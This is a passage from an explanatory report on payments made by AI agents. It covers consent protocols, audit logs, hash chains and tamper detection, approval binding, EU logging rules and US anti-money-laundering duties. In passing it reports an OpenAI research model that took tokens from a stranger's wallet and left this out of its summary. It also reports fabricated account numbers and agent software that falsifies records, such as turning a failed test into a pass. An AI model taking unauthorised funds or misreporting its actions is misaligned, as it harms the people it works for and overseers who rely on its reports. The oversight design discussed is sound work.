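Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, is compatible with AP2. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardizes how the parties define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardizes how they represent and verify it. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) describes a chain of signatures in which the card's provider vouches for the user's key, the user signs the instruction, and the agent signs the final purchase. The user's signature is valid for about 15 minutes if they have seen the basket, and for between 24 hours and 30 days if the agent is to act alone. A 30-day signature gives an attacker much more time than the hour in AP2's shoe example.

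The software can check the amount, the payee and the merchant, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are included only for information. An agent that bought running shoes in size 40 instead of 42 would pass those checks, unless the user had restricted it to particular item numbers. When an agent buys alone, the merchant can decide whether to ask for further confirmation (Fourez, 2026, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*). This leaves part of the decision to escalate with the seller, who normally wants the sale to go through but stands to lose money if the buyer disputes the charge.

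Visa's protocol deals mainly with the agent's identity. An agent approved by Visa signs its requests to a shop so that the shop can tell it from a malicious bot, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* says a label in each request shows whether the agent is browsing or purchasing. The agent can also carry payment data, but doesn't have to. A valid signature shows that the agent is genuine, but not that it has understood its user. Visa has a separate service for that problem, Intelligent Commerce. Cybersource's *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* says the service verifies whether an agent is acting in line with the customer's intent.

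OpenAI and Stripe designed the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases inside a chat application. The shopper confirms the basket, and the merchant receives a payment token with a maximum amount and an expiry time.

Programs that buy data or computing from other programs can use x402 or Stripe's Machine Payments Protocol. The seller's server answers a request with a price, the buyer's software pays, and the server delivers. Neither protocol requires a person to approve a payment, and a completed payment doesn't show that anyone wanted the purchase. Developers can add that evidence. For example, AP2's documentation includes a sample in which an agent pays through x402 under a user's mandate.

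| Protocol | What it records | Who sees it | Limits | What brings a person in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Signed mandates for goods and payment; receipts | The merchant sees the goods; the card side sees the payment | Amount, budget, recurrence, payees, items, expiry | Approval of the mandate; a constraint nobody can check; a vague request; an identity check |
| Verifiable Intent | Signatures of the card's provider, the user and, for autonomous purchases, the agent | The merchant sees the goods; the network sees the payment | Amount, items, merchants or payees, expiry | The user's signature; a merchant's request for confirmation |
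| Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's signed request; browsing or purchasing | The merchant | None in Visa's overview | Nothing in Visa's overview |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The basket, the order and a payment token | The merchant, the chat application and the payment processor | Amount and expiry of the token | Confirmation of the basket |
| x402 | The price and a stablecoin payment | The seller; anyone who reads a public blockchain | The price of the request; the buyer's software may add caps | Nothing in the protocol |
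| Machine Payments Protocol | The price and the payment | The seller and the payment provider | The price of the request; the buyer's software may add caps | Nothing in the protocol |

PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winning protocol, because there probably won't be one. Meta and the software company Sierra are developing another standard, for how personal agents deal with businesses, and Stripe and Walmart are among the companies involved, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that the three companies are trying to make agent protocols compatible with one another. Until they succeed, a company whose agent uses several protocols will have to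 add up the spending itself.

### Telling the bank that an agent is paying

Issuers, like merchants, may mistake an agent's normal behaviour, such as forty small purchases in ten minutes, for fraud. An issuer that knows an agent is paying can compare the payments with those of other agents or ask for evidence of the user's approval.

In the first version of AP2, the payment mandate was meant to show the issuer that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. In version 0.2, the payment mandate has no separate field for either fact, but a checker can still infer that the agent acted alone if the agent signed the closed mandate under an open one. The specification also allows, but does not require, the merchant to attach a signal about the agent when it sends the payment to the issuer.

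Retailers may already get more detail than banks. Mastercard offers them data on whether the agent acted alone, what was in the basket, and the limits and time window the customer set. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a framework for card payments generally that would give the parties to a payment access to what the consumer authorised. Merchants, issuers and networks don't routinely exchange this information today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

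### Spending limits on cards and wallets

A principal can also limit an agent without any of these protocols by giving it its own card or wallet. A company might issue its agent a virtual card with a maximum per payment, a monthly limit and a list of permitted types of shop. The issuer declines any payment that breaks these rules, even at a shop that has no special arrangements for agents. Muse's virtual card applies the same idea to a single purchase.

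Dakota's wallets offer similar controls for stablecoins, with caps on each payment, on the total in a period and on the total per payee. Dakota says confusing the last two is the most common way for a mandate to authorise more than the customer intended. A shared cap of $10,000 a month lets the agent spend $10,000 in all, while a cap of $10,000 per payee lets it spend $30,000 across three payees. Dakota also counts developer fees towards the cap, so a $100 cap would block a $100 payment with a $10 fee.

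Even a correctly set limit covers only part of what the principal meant. Suppose the example company gives its agent a card with a $1,000 limit and tells it to buy printer paper, but the agent buys a $900 office chair from the company's usual supplier. The issuer approves the purchase because the amount and the shop are both acceptable, although nobody authorised a chair. Lowering the limit to $100 would block the chair, but it would also block a $300 order of paper and still allow a $90 desk lamp.

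An AP2 checkout mandate that listed only paper would block both the chair and the lamp, because the supplier would have to check the basket against the list. But the supplier has to support mandates. According to *AP2 Mandates*, part of the documentation for Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers the wider shopping process, AP2 applies in UCP only if both the business and the agent's platform have adopted it. If a supplier didn't support mandates, the company would have to rely on the card limit and on somebody noticing the chair in the log.

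## What must a log contain for someone to reconstruct a payment?

Suppose an employee of the example company notices a $480 payment to a supplier nobody recognises. An investigator would want to know who authorised the agent to pay, what the agent had read, which model and tools it used, how much went to which account, and who approved the payment. The bank statement gives the amount and the payee. The rest has to come from a log, perhaps months later, when the agent runs on a newer model and the approver has forgotten the invoice.

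### The record of a $480 invoice

In the fictional record below, the agent's payments go through a gateway, a program that checks each request and passes it to the bank. The agent cannot edit the gateway's settings or records.

| Question | Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Payment number | P-0482, 17 November 2026 | Gateway |
| Who authorised it? | Authority | Finance manager; the agent may pay invoices until 31 December | Gateway |
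| | Policy in force | Version 7: up to $1,000 per payment; approval for new payees | Gateway |
| | Instruction | "Pay this week's invoices for goods that have arrived" | Agent's software |
| What did the agent see? | Documents | Invoice 2291 and delivery note 118, with a hash of each | Document store |
| | Source of the account number | Invoice 2291, received by email | Agent's software |
| Which model and tools acted? | Versions | Model 4.1; agent software 2.8; tool definitions 15 | Agent's software |
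| | Tool calls | Read email, 10:01; read delivery note, 10:01; request payment, 10:02 | Agent's software |
| | Stated reason | "Invoice matches the delivery note" | Agent's software |
| Who approved it? | Reason for the hold | First payment to this payee | Gateway |
| | Approval | Office manager, 10:14, by phone app | Approval app |
| | Hash of the approved payment | 7c1e…93 | Approval app |
| What was paid? | Amount | 48,000 cents (US$480.00) | Gateway |
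| | Payee | Sample Paper Co., account ending 4417 | Gateway |
| | Hash of the payment sent | 7c1e…93 | Gateway |
| | Outcome | Credit transfer completed at 10:15, reference 88301 | Bank |

The source of the account number is easy to leave out of a log. If the log includes it and the real seller of the paper complains about not being paid, the investigator can see that the agent copied the number from an emailed invoice, the office manager approved that account and the bank sent the money there. Somebody probably forged the invoice. Without the source, the investigator could not rule out that the agent made up the account number, as Claudius did in Anthropic's shop.

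The version numbers let the investigator judge the payment by the rules that applied at the time. Without them, a $480 payment that was acceptable in November under a $1,000 limit would look like a breach if the company had since cut the limit to $400. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) calls for recording the versions of the tool definitions and approval settings as well as the model.

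The payment number links entries that different systems write. Zhao's worked example concerns emails rather than payments. One message has no such number, and the firm lost the approval records for that hour while moving its storage. Zhao calls the case "undecidable" because an approval may have existed and been lost with the other records.

Some data, such as access tokens, should stay out of the log. An access token is a digital credential that lets an agent use an account, so a thief who found one in the log could start a new transaction for a larger amount. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026), which develops technical standards for the internet, recommends logging a hash or an identifier of the token instead.

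### Proposals for audit trails

Much of the current work builds on *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), in which Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed identifiers that tell other parties an agent is involved, monitoring that can stop an action as it happens, and activity logs for use after an incident. An identifier could come with an "agent card" that lists the agent's user, developer and permissions. A regulator that received reports of a scam could then trace the transactions to one agent and ask the company running it to investigate or shut it down. Chan and colleagues offered these measures as options for study and did not call for their immediate adoption. In 2025, South and colleagues, including Chan, argued for "authenticated delegation", which would let others verify who had authorised an agent to act.

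Standards bodies have started to turn such ideas into specifications. The IETF's advice on tokens comes from *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft that one of its working groups has since adopted. Other IETF drafts are proposals of a kind that anyone may submit. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common file format with mandatory fields for the agent's identity, the type of action and its outcome. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) aims to link records that several organisations keep. Outside the IETF, *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes receipts written by the service that receives an agent's request.

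| Proposal | What it would record | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Selected inputs and outputs, in more detail for riskier agents | The company running the agent; the services it uses |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Agent, user, tool, requested action, decision, time, risk assessment, withdrawn permissions | The organisation deploying the agent |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Intent, delegation, authorisation and execution | The parties involved, each with its own part |
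| *Notarized Agents* | A receipt for each request a service receives | A log operator, with contents that the agent's owner can decrypt |

The minimum fields in the IETF draft would not be enough to reconstruct the $480 invoice payment. Zhao points out that they include the action but not its details, such as the recipient. An entry reading "pay invoice: allowed" would therefore comply without giving the amount or the account. The July 2026 draft on AI documentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is even less useful for recording payments, because it covers models and datasets and leaves whole systems, including their approval steps, for later.

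### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

A complete record is of little use if someone can edit it without being detected. Most of these designs use a hash chain, in which each entry's code depends on the previous entry's code. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's 1991 work on time-stamping documents.

A toy version of the chain is simple enough to check by hand. It starts from zero, and for each entry it multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the payment in dollars and keeps the last three digits as the new code.

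| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12 for a data file | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 012 |
| 2 | $480 for the invoice | 7 × 12 + 480 = 564 | 564 |
| 3 | $300 for office supplies | 7 × 564 + 300 = 4,248 | 248 |

Suppose someone later changes the $480 to $180. The calculation for entry 2 now gives 264, which doesn't match the stored 564. The forger can replace 564 with 264, but then the calculation for entry 3 gives 148 instead of the stored 248. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because the code for entry 3 would then be calculated from 012, which gives 384 instead of 248.

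A forger who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every code after it, which leaves a chain with no errors. The company can detect this by sending the latest code to an outsider, such as its auditor, every evening. If the auditor has 248 on file but the forged chain ends in 148, the mismatch shows that the log was changed.

The toy formula is too weak for real use because changing the $480 to $1,480 would give the same code, 564. Sharif's format applies SHA-256, a standard hash function, to the whole entry. Nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same SHA-256 code.

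### Payments that never reached the log

Now suppose the agent also sends $400 to a stranger and no entry records it. The codes are still 012, 564 and 248, and the auditor's copy still matches. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes one such logging system and states that completeness is not one of the system's goals. The system protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that every event reaches it.

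Zhao proves a general version of this point. If the only evidence is a log that the audited party writes, a history in which a person approved every payment can produce the same log as one with an extra, unapproved payment that nobody recorded. An auditor therefore can't confirm that a person approved every payment.

The bank's record separates the two histories.

| Bank statement | Agent's log | Result |
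|---|---|---|
| $12 | Entry 1 | Match |
| $480 | Entry 2 | Match |
| $400 | No entry | Unlogged payment |
| $300 | Entry 3 | Match |

The company should also check that every log entry has a matching payment. If one doesn't, the transfer may have failed, or the agent's software may have logged a payment it never attempted. Software can do the matching, preferably by payment number, because many of the example company's 1,800 small payments a month will have the same amount. Daily matching is better than waiting for a monthly statement, since an unlogged bank transfer becomes harder to recover as time passes.

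Some purchases never appear individually on the bank statement. If the company pays $500 in advance to a data supplier and the agent spends it in $12 purchases, the statement shows one payment, so the company also needs the supplier's account history. Reconciliation also misses money from accounts the company doesn't know about, such as the stranger's wallet that OpenAI's research model used.

Receipts from sellers, as in *Notarized Agents*, can show what the agent bought. But a missing receipt is weak evidence, because the agent may have done nothing or used a service that issues no receipts.

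### Tying the approval to the payment

If a log entry records only that the office manager approved "the invoice" at 10:14, a reader can't tell which payment the manager saw. A manipulated agent could show the manager a request to pay the usual paper supplier $480 and then send the money to a different account.

In the sample record, the approval app calculates a hash from the payee's account, the amount, the currency and the invoice number, and signs it when the manager approves. Before sending the money, the gateway calculates the hash of the actual payment. If one digit of the account number has changed, the hashes differ and the gateway refuses the payment. AP2 ties its mandates to a shop's checkout in a similar way. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes that the signed record commit to the exact request the system sends after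 authorisation.

The approval also has to come from outside the agent. Kasselman and colleagues do not consider a click in the agent's own interface sufficient authorisation. They suggest sending the request to an authenticator app on the user's phone and having a separate server record the answer. In Zhao's worked example, an agent's log contains a user's confirmation for an email to a press address, but the server that issues approvals has no record of an approval. If that server's log is complete, the email broke the firm's policy, even if the user meant to approve it.

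This also works when a manager approves several payments at once. One approval could list five invoices with their accounts and amounts, and the gateway could check each payment against the list. The hash proves which payments the manager approved, but not that the manager read the list.

### Can the agent's own account be trusted?

An agent usually ends a task by summarizing what it did, and the summary can omit something important. OpenAI's research model did not mention the tokens it had taken. A purchasing agent might fail to open a delivery note, pay the invoice anyway and report only that it had paid.

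The more detailed record kept by the software around the model can also be wrong. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used program, left out requests the model had made, and nothing in the saved record revealed the gap. When the model sent several requests at once, SWE-agent rejected them and recorded neither the requests nor the rejection.

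Dai and colleagues gave another program a hash chain and made it write false records. The program left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others. The chain verified all 28 records because nobody had changed them after the program wrote them.

Careful reading did not reliably reveal which records had been altered. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked people and AI models to identify the altered ones. Three people read each record, and the majority flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones. The model that best separated the two groups flagged 49% and 5%, respectively.

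Comparing the record with a second one worked much better. The researchers kept a separate ledger of the messages between the software and the model, and of the programs that ran. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The researchers also tried software that changed a failed test result to a pass both in its log and in its messages to the model. The ledger of messages then contained the false result too, but the record of the programs that had run exposed it in all 11 cases.

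These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and a payment agent may fail differently. Checking payments is easier in one respect, because the company's bank already keeps an independent record of the money. But the bank doesn't record what the agent read or which tools it called, so the company needs a gateway or a similar program to record that. The AI model's provider may also keep copies of the model calls, which the company can compare with its own log. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the ledger exactly. Chan and colleagues note that some providers offer business customers a service without logs, and a company that chose such a service would lose this check.

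The log should include the agent's stated reasons for the payment, labelled as its own words. An investigator can use them to decide where to look, but should check any claim the agent makes, such as that the invoice matched the delivery note, against other records.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article has no general list of required fields, and Zhao observes that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

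Article 19 applies to providers, which in the Act means companies that develop a system or market it under their own name. They must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. The compliance guide Agent Liability EU explains that Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

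These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, many of which had been due in August 2026, without changing the wording of the three articles. One reason given in the recitals is the delay in preparing technical standards. A European and an international standard on AI logging were still awaiting final approval in September.

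| High-risk systems | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | Employment, education, access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | Safety components of machinery | 2 August 2028 |

The dates and the listed uses come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in regulated products, the Commission may also limit some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where product law already gives equal protection.

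The example company's purchasing agent probably falls outside these rules, because buying paper and paying invoices are not listed uses. An agent that assessed people's creditworthiness would normally be covered. The AI Act doesn't specify what most payment agents must log, so a company using one has to decide based on its own risks and the other laws that apply to it.

### How much to keep, and for how long

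Developers have good reason to log everything, because an investigator can't know in advance which web page or email will matter, and no one can recover a message that wasn't stored. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI agents are in some ways easier to follow than human agents, because developers can design them to record their activities automatically.

The cost of storage is a weak objection to keeping full records at a company of this size. If a full record takes one megabyte, 2,000 payments a month produce two gigabytes, which costs a few cents a month to store online. The outside ledger in Dai and colleagues' study took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, but even a ledger that large would add little to the cost. A provider with millions of users would pay more.

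Privacy is a stronger objection. A household agent's log could reveal its user's medicines, donations and travel, and a company's log could show which employee needed an orthopaedic chair. Chan and colleagues warn that data about agents may amount to data about their users, and that governments or companies could use it for surveillance. They recommend giving each reader only the records and detail that the reader's job requires.

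Selective disclosure makes this practical. The company keeps the invoice encrypted in a separate store and puts only its hash in the chain. If the auditor asks about the $480 payment, the company releases that one invoice, and the auditor checks it against the hash without seeing the other 1,999 payments. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) similarly includes a sample record of a suspicious request for €184,000 that points to the email and the alert instead of copying them.

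A hash alone doesn't hide a short or predictable piece of data. Anyone could hash every amount from $1 to $1,000 and see which one matched, so the software should add a long random number to the data before hashing it. Encryption also hides the data, but in *Notarized Agents*, an owner who loses the private key can never read the old receipts again.

The company can also delete sensitive material earlier than the rest. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log in which encrypted contents can be erased while the rows and their hashes are kept, so the hash chain can still be verified. The example company might use three retention periods.

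| Part of the record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payment, approval, versions, hashes and invoice | As long as the company's accounts | Tax, audits and disputes |
| Emails and web pages the agent read | 18 months | An audit early next year may examine a payment from last January |
| Full messages between the agent and the model | Six months, or longer during an investigation | Some failures come to light only after months |

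Keeping the messages for a shorter period would be risky. OpenAI found its research model's deliberations about the tokens 91 days after the event, so a company that deleted such messages after 90 days would not have found them.

The remaining risk is that nobody reads the log. If each record takes three minutes, reading all 2,000 takes 100 hours a month. The wrong payments total $1,556, so paying someone more than $15.56 an hour to read the records would cost more than the money at risk. The company is better off having software match every payment with the bank's records and a person read the mismatches and a random sample.

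Reading a sample of 60 records takes three hours. At the normal error rate of 1%, the sample has about a 45% chance of including at least one wrong payment. If the error rate rises to 5%, perhaps after a model upgrade, the chance rises to 95%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to notice that an agent has got worse, though it will miss most individual errors. These figures assume the reader recognises every wrong payment in the sample. If readers recognised only 37%, the rate at which people spotted altered records in Dai and colleagues' test, the chance of noticing the rise in a given month would be about 67%.

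## What must banks record and report under anti-money-laundering rules?

A company can keep its agent's log private, but its bank has separate records of the same payments and must report some of that information to the government. In the United States, these duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its regulations. They are meant to help the authorities trace criminals' money, so they do little for a company whose agent has simply bought the wrong thing.

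American banks must report suspicious transactions and large amounts of cash to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. They must also attach the sender's details to larger transfers. Money services businesses, which are non-bank firms such as money transmitters and currency exchangers, have similar duties.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who files or sends it | Who receives it | Deadline |
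|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency transaction report | More than $10,000 in cash in one business day | The bank or other financial institution | FinCEN | 15 days after the transaction |
| Suspicious activity report by a bank | Suspicion, and at least $5,000 | The bank | FinCEN | 30 days after the bank detects the facts, or 60 if it has no suspect |
| Suspicious activity report by a money services business | Suspicion, and usually at least $2,000 | The money services business | FinCEN | 30 days after it detects the facts |
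| Travel rule | A transfer of $3,000 or more | The sender's institution and any intermediary | The next institution in the chain | When the institution sends the order |

### Cash over $10,000

*§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires banks to file a currency transaction report for any deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other payment of more than $10,000 in cash. A deposit of exactly $10,000 needs no report. Because the amount alone triggers the report, banks must report large cash transactions even when the money is legal. This helps explain why financial institutions filed about 167 million of these reports in fiscal years 2014–2023, according to the GAO, the audit office that works for Congress.

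eCFR's *§ 1010.306 Filing of reports* sets the 15-day deadline and requires the institution to keep a copy for five years. Before completing the transaction, the institution must identify the person handling the cash and anyone they are acting for, according to the IRS, the US tax authority.

FinCEN can set lower thresholds for particular places. From March 2026, some money services businesses along the southwest border had to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to PolicyRisk's *New Rules Proposed to Fight Money Laundering Better*.

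### $12,000 in three visits

Suppose a restaurant owner makes three cash deposits of $4,000 at three branches of the same bank on 1 December 2026. eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* counts all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution, and treats the deposits as a single transaction if the bank knows that they are by or for the same person. The bank would then have to file a report by 16 December, because the $12,000 total is over the $10,000 threshold. It would have to do the same if three employees had each deposited $4,000 for the restaurant.

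Banks total cash in and cash out separately, so an $8,000 deposit and a $4,000 withdrawal on the same day would not need a report. The timing and the owner's purpose also matter.

| The three $4,000 deposits | Currency transaction report? | Suspicious activity report? | Has the owner broken the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day, three branches | Yes, if the bank knows they belong together | Only if the bank suspects something | Only if the owner split the cash to avoid the report |
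| Saturday, Sunday and Monday | Yes, because weekend deposits count as Monday's | Only if the bank suspects something | Only if the owner split the cash to avoid the report |
| Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, each day's takings | No | No | No |
| Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, one sum split to avoid the report | No | Yes, if the bank suspects this | Yes |
| One day, three different banks, one sum split to avoid the report | No | Not required, because each bank sees only $4,000 | Yes |

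Splitting cash to avoid the report is called structuring. It is a crime even if the owner earned the money legally, and it can carry up to five years in prison. eCFR's *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions* also bans attempting structuring or helping with it. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) adds that deposits can count as structuring even if they don't exceed $10,000 at any one institution on any one day. An owner who splits cash among three banks to avoid the report is therefore breaking the law, even though none of the banks is likely to notice.

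### Reports based on suspicion

A bank must use its judgment to decide when a suspicious activity report is required. eCFR's *§ 1020.320 Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires one when the bank has reason to suspect that transactions totalling at least $5,000 involve money from crime, are designed to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's rules, or have no apparent lawful purpose. A payment that is unusual for the customer also qualifies if the bank has investigated it and found no reasonable explanation.

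The rule covers attempted transactions, so a bank that blocks a payment may still have to report it. The bank can also voluntarily report sums below the threshold. If the crime is still going on, the bank must phone law enforcement immediately and still file the report. But the rule doesn't require the bank to hold the payment, and a report due within 30 days will usually arrive too late to stop it.

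The forged $480 invoice from the previous section would fall below the $5,000 threshold, so the company's bank could report it but would not have to. The forger's bank might receive similar payments from other companies. If eleven companies had each paid $480 into the same account, the total would be $5,280, and that bank would have to file a report if it suspected fraud.

The report is confidential, so a bank may discuss the payment with the company but must not reveal that it has filed a report. The company's log therefore cannot show whether the bank has reported its agent's payments. NASCUS's *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries* includes a joint statement that FinCEN and the banking regulators issued in September 2026 on keeping these reports confidential when talking to customers.

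Money services businesses have a lower reporting threshold, generally $2,000, under eCFR's *§ 1022.320 Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions*. They must also consider whether a transaction is part of a suspicious pattern. The rule has a separate ground for reporting transactions that use the business to facilitate crime, but none for payments that are out of character for the customer.

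### Information that travels with a transfer

The travel rule requires financial institutions to send information to the next bank instead of the government. For a transfer of $3,000 or more, the sender's institution must pass on the sender's name, address and account number, the amount, the date and the recipient's institution, according to BankersOnline's *Sec. 1010.410 Records to be made and retained by financial institutions*. It must also pass on the recipient's name, address and account number if it has them. An intermediary must forward what it receives, so investigators can follow the money from bank to bank.

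Banks must also keep their own records of these transfers. eCFR's *§ 1020.410 Records to be made and retained by banks* lists what they must record, which for an established customer does not include who placed the order. So if the example company's agent sends $4,000 to a supplier, the required record is the same as if the finance manager had sent it. The cash rules, by contrast, require the bank to identify the individual at the counter.

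Many electronic payments are exempt from the travel rule, whatever their size, because the regulations exclude transfers made at a point of sale or through an automated clearing house, the network used for direct debits and most payroll payments. If the example company pays its 20 large invoices, of about $4,000 each, the rule requires all 20 payments to carry the sender's details if they are made by wire, but not if they are made by card. The other 1,980 payments are too small for the rule to apply either way.

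### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In their October 2025 guidance, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report. The bank needs some reason to suspect an attempt to evade the rules. Banks also don't have to document a decision not to file, or run a separate review of a customer after each report. FinCEN suggested in 2000 that banks report continuing activity at least every 90 days, and over time people came to treat this as a requirement. The guidance clarifies existing law without changing it.

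A larger reform is still at the proposal stage. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), published in April, would have each institution assess its own risks and put more effort into higher-risk customers than lower-risk ones. Once a bank had set up a proper programme, regulators could take serious action over how it ran the programme only for significant or systemic failures, and would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice. FinCEN (2026) says in a summary that it consulted the Federal Reserve and three other banking regulators on the proposal so that they could propose matching changes to their own rules. The accounting firm BDO still listed the rule as a proposal in its tracker in August and expected institutions to have roughly 12 months to comply once it became final.

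The April proposal would not change the reporting thresholds, but some lawmakers want to raise them. A Senate bill from October 2025, reproduced by Congress.wiki (2025), would raise the cash threshold from $10,000 to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. It would also raise the threshold for suspicious activity reports from $5,000 to $10,000 for banks and from $2,000 to $3,000 for money services businesses. In June 2026, members of the House of Representatives asked FinCEN for higher thresholds, citing an estimated $59 billion a year in compliance costs, as the law firm Orrick (2026) reported. When asked about the thresholds in July, FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, said they were "being discussed at the highest levels of Treasury leadership" (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). The amounts in the regulations had not changed by mid-August.

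In 2020 FinCEN proposed lowering the travel rule's threshold to $250 for transfers into or out of the United States, and joined the Federal Reserve in proposing the same for banks' own records. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that the agencies withdrew both proposals on 9 November 2026, so the thresholds remain at $3,000. The agencies cited the time that had passed and changes in cryptocurrency markets and law.

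The argument for a $250 threshold was that suspicious transfers can be small. *Regulators Dropped the $250 Transfer Rule* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, summarises FinCEN's analysis of about 2,000 reports that it had linked to possible terrorist financing. The reports covered about 1.29 million transfers, with a median of about $255. But these were suspicious activity reports, so money transmitters had already spotted the transfers without a $250 threshold, and the sample cannot show how many others they missed. The agencies estimated that the threshold would add at least 3.3 million hours of work a year.

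### The EU, the UK and the international standard

The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, 2024/1624, applies from 10 July 2027. It sets no minimum amount for reporting a suspicion. It also bars businesses from accepting more than €10,000 in cash for goods or services. A firm that suspects a payment must hold it until it has reported to the national authority, and can normally go ahead unless the authority instructs otherwise within three working days. A separate EU regulation already requires crypto firms to send identifying information with transfers of any size. A $12 stablecoin payment through such a firm would therefore carry identifying details that American firms need not send for transfers below $3,000.

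In the UK, firms must report suspicions to the National Crime Agency whatever the amount involved, but they have no general duty to report large cash deposits. A firm can ask the agency for consent before making a suspicious payment, and the agency has seven working days to refuse. Like the EU's three-day hold, this combines a report with an escalation, because the firm holds the payment while an outside body decides.

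The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard. Its Recommendation 16 lets countries relax the information requirements for transfers up to 1,000 dollars or euros, a third of the American threshold. It also exempts card purchases of goods and services as long as the card number accompanies the payment. FATF revised the recommendation in June 2025 and gave countries until the end of 2030 to apply the changes.

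### Do any of these duties fall on an agent or its developer?

US reporting duties apply to financial institutions. FinCEN's April proposal covers eleven types, including banks, casinos, money services businesses and operators of credit card systems, but not AI agents or their developers. A developer that only supplies software, and leaves the money with the user's bank, therefore does not have to file reports.

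The bank's customer is the person or company that opened the account. An agent is not a legal person and cannot open one, so the bank checks the identity of the person or company it acts for. If an agent's provider makes payments for thousands of users from a single account of its own, the provider is the customer, and the bank may not know which user is behind a payment.

A provider that handles users' money in this way may itself be a money services business. It would then have to register with FinCEN, run an anti-money-laundering programme and report suspicious activity. There are exemptions, for example for firms that process payments for sellers, so whether these rules apply to a provider depends on the details of its service.

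Under FinCEN's 2019 guidance on virtual currency, the regulatory treatment of a cryptocurrency wallet provider depends on who owns the money, where it is held, whether the owner deals directly with the payment system, and whether the provider has total independent control. The guidance predates today's agents, but it is fairly clear about the simpler arrangements.

| Wallet arrangement | Is the provider a money transmitter? |
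|---|---|
| The company holds the only key, and the provider supplies the software | No |
| Each payment needs a signature from both the company and the provider | Usually not, because the provider cannot pay alone |
| The provider holds the key and the money, and pays when the company asks | Yes |
| The provider runs the agent and stores its key, and the company sets the limits | Unclear, but more likely if the provider could move the money without the company |

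The last arrangement suits an agent that works around the clock. The company's limits restrain the agent but may not restrain the provider if its staff can use the key. This may weaken the argument a provider might make that the company controls the money because it set the limits.

The ban on structuring applies to everyone, including developers and users, but only if they intend to evade the reporting or recordkeeping rules. Suppose the example company's agent splits an $8,000 wire transfer into four of $2,000 because smaller transfers have gone through faster in the past. The regulation quoted above covers only cash, but the underlying statute, 31 U.S.C. 5324, also forbids splitting transfers to avoid the $3,000 recordkeeping rule. If nobody at the company intended to avoid that rule, there is probably no offence. But the bank sees only the four transfers, and because they total more than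 $5,000, it would have to report them if they looked like evasion. A log showing why the agent split the payment would help the company explain the transfers.

Splitting an order to stay under the company's own $1,000 approval threshold defeats the company's controls, but it is not structuring in the legal sense, because that threshold is not a reporting or recordkeeping rule under the Act.

### Why cash reports rarely apply to agents

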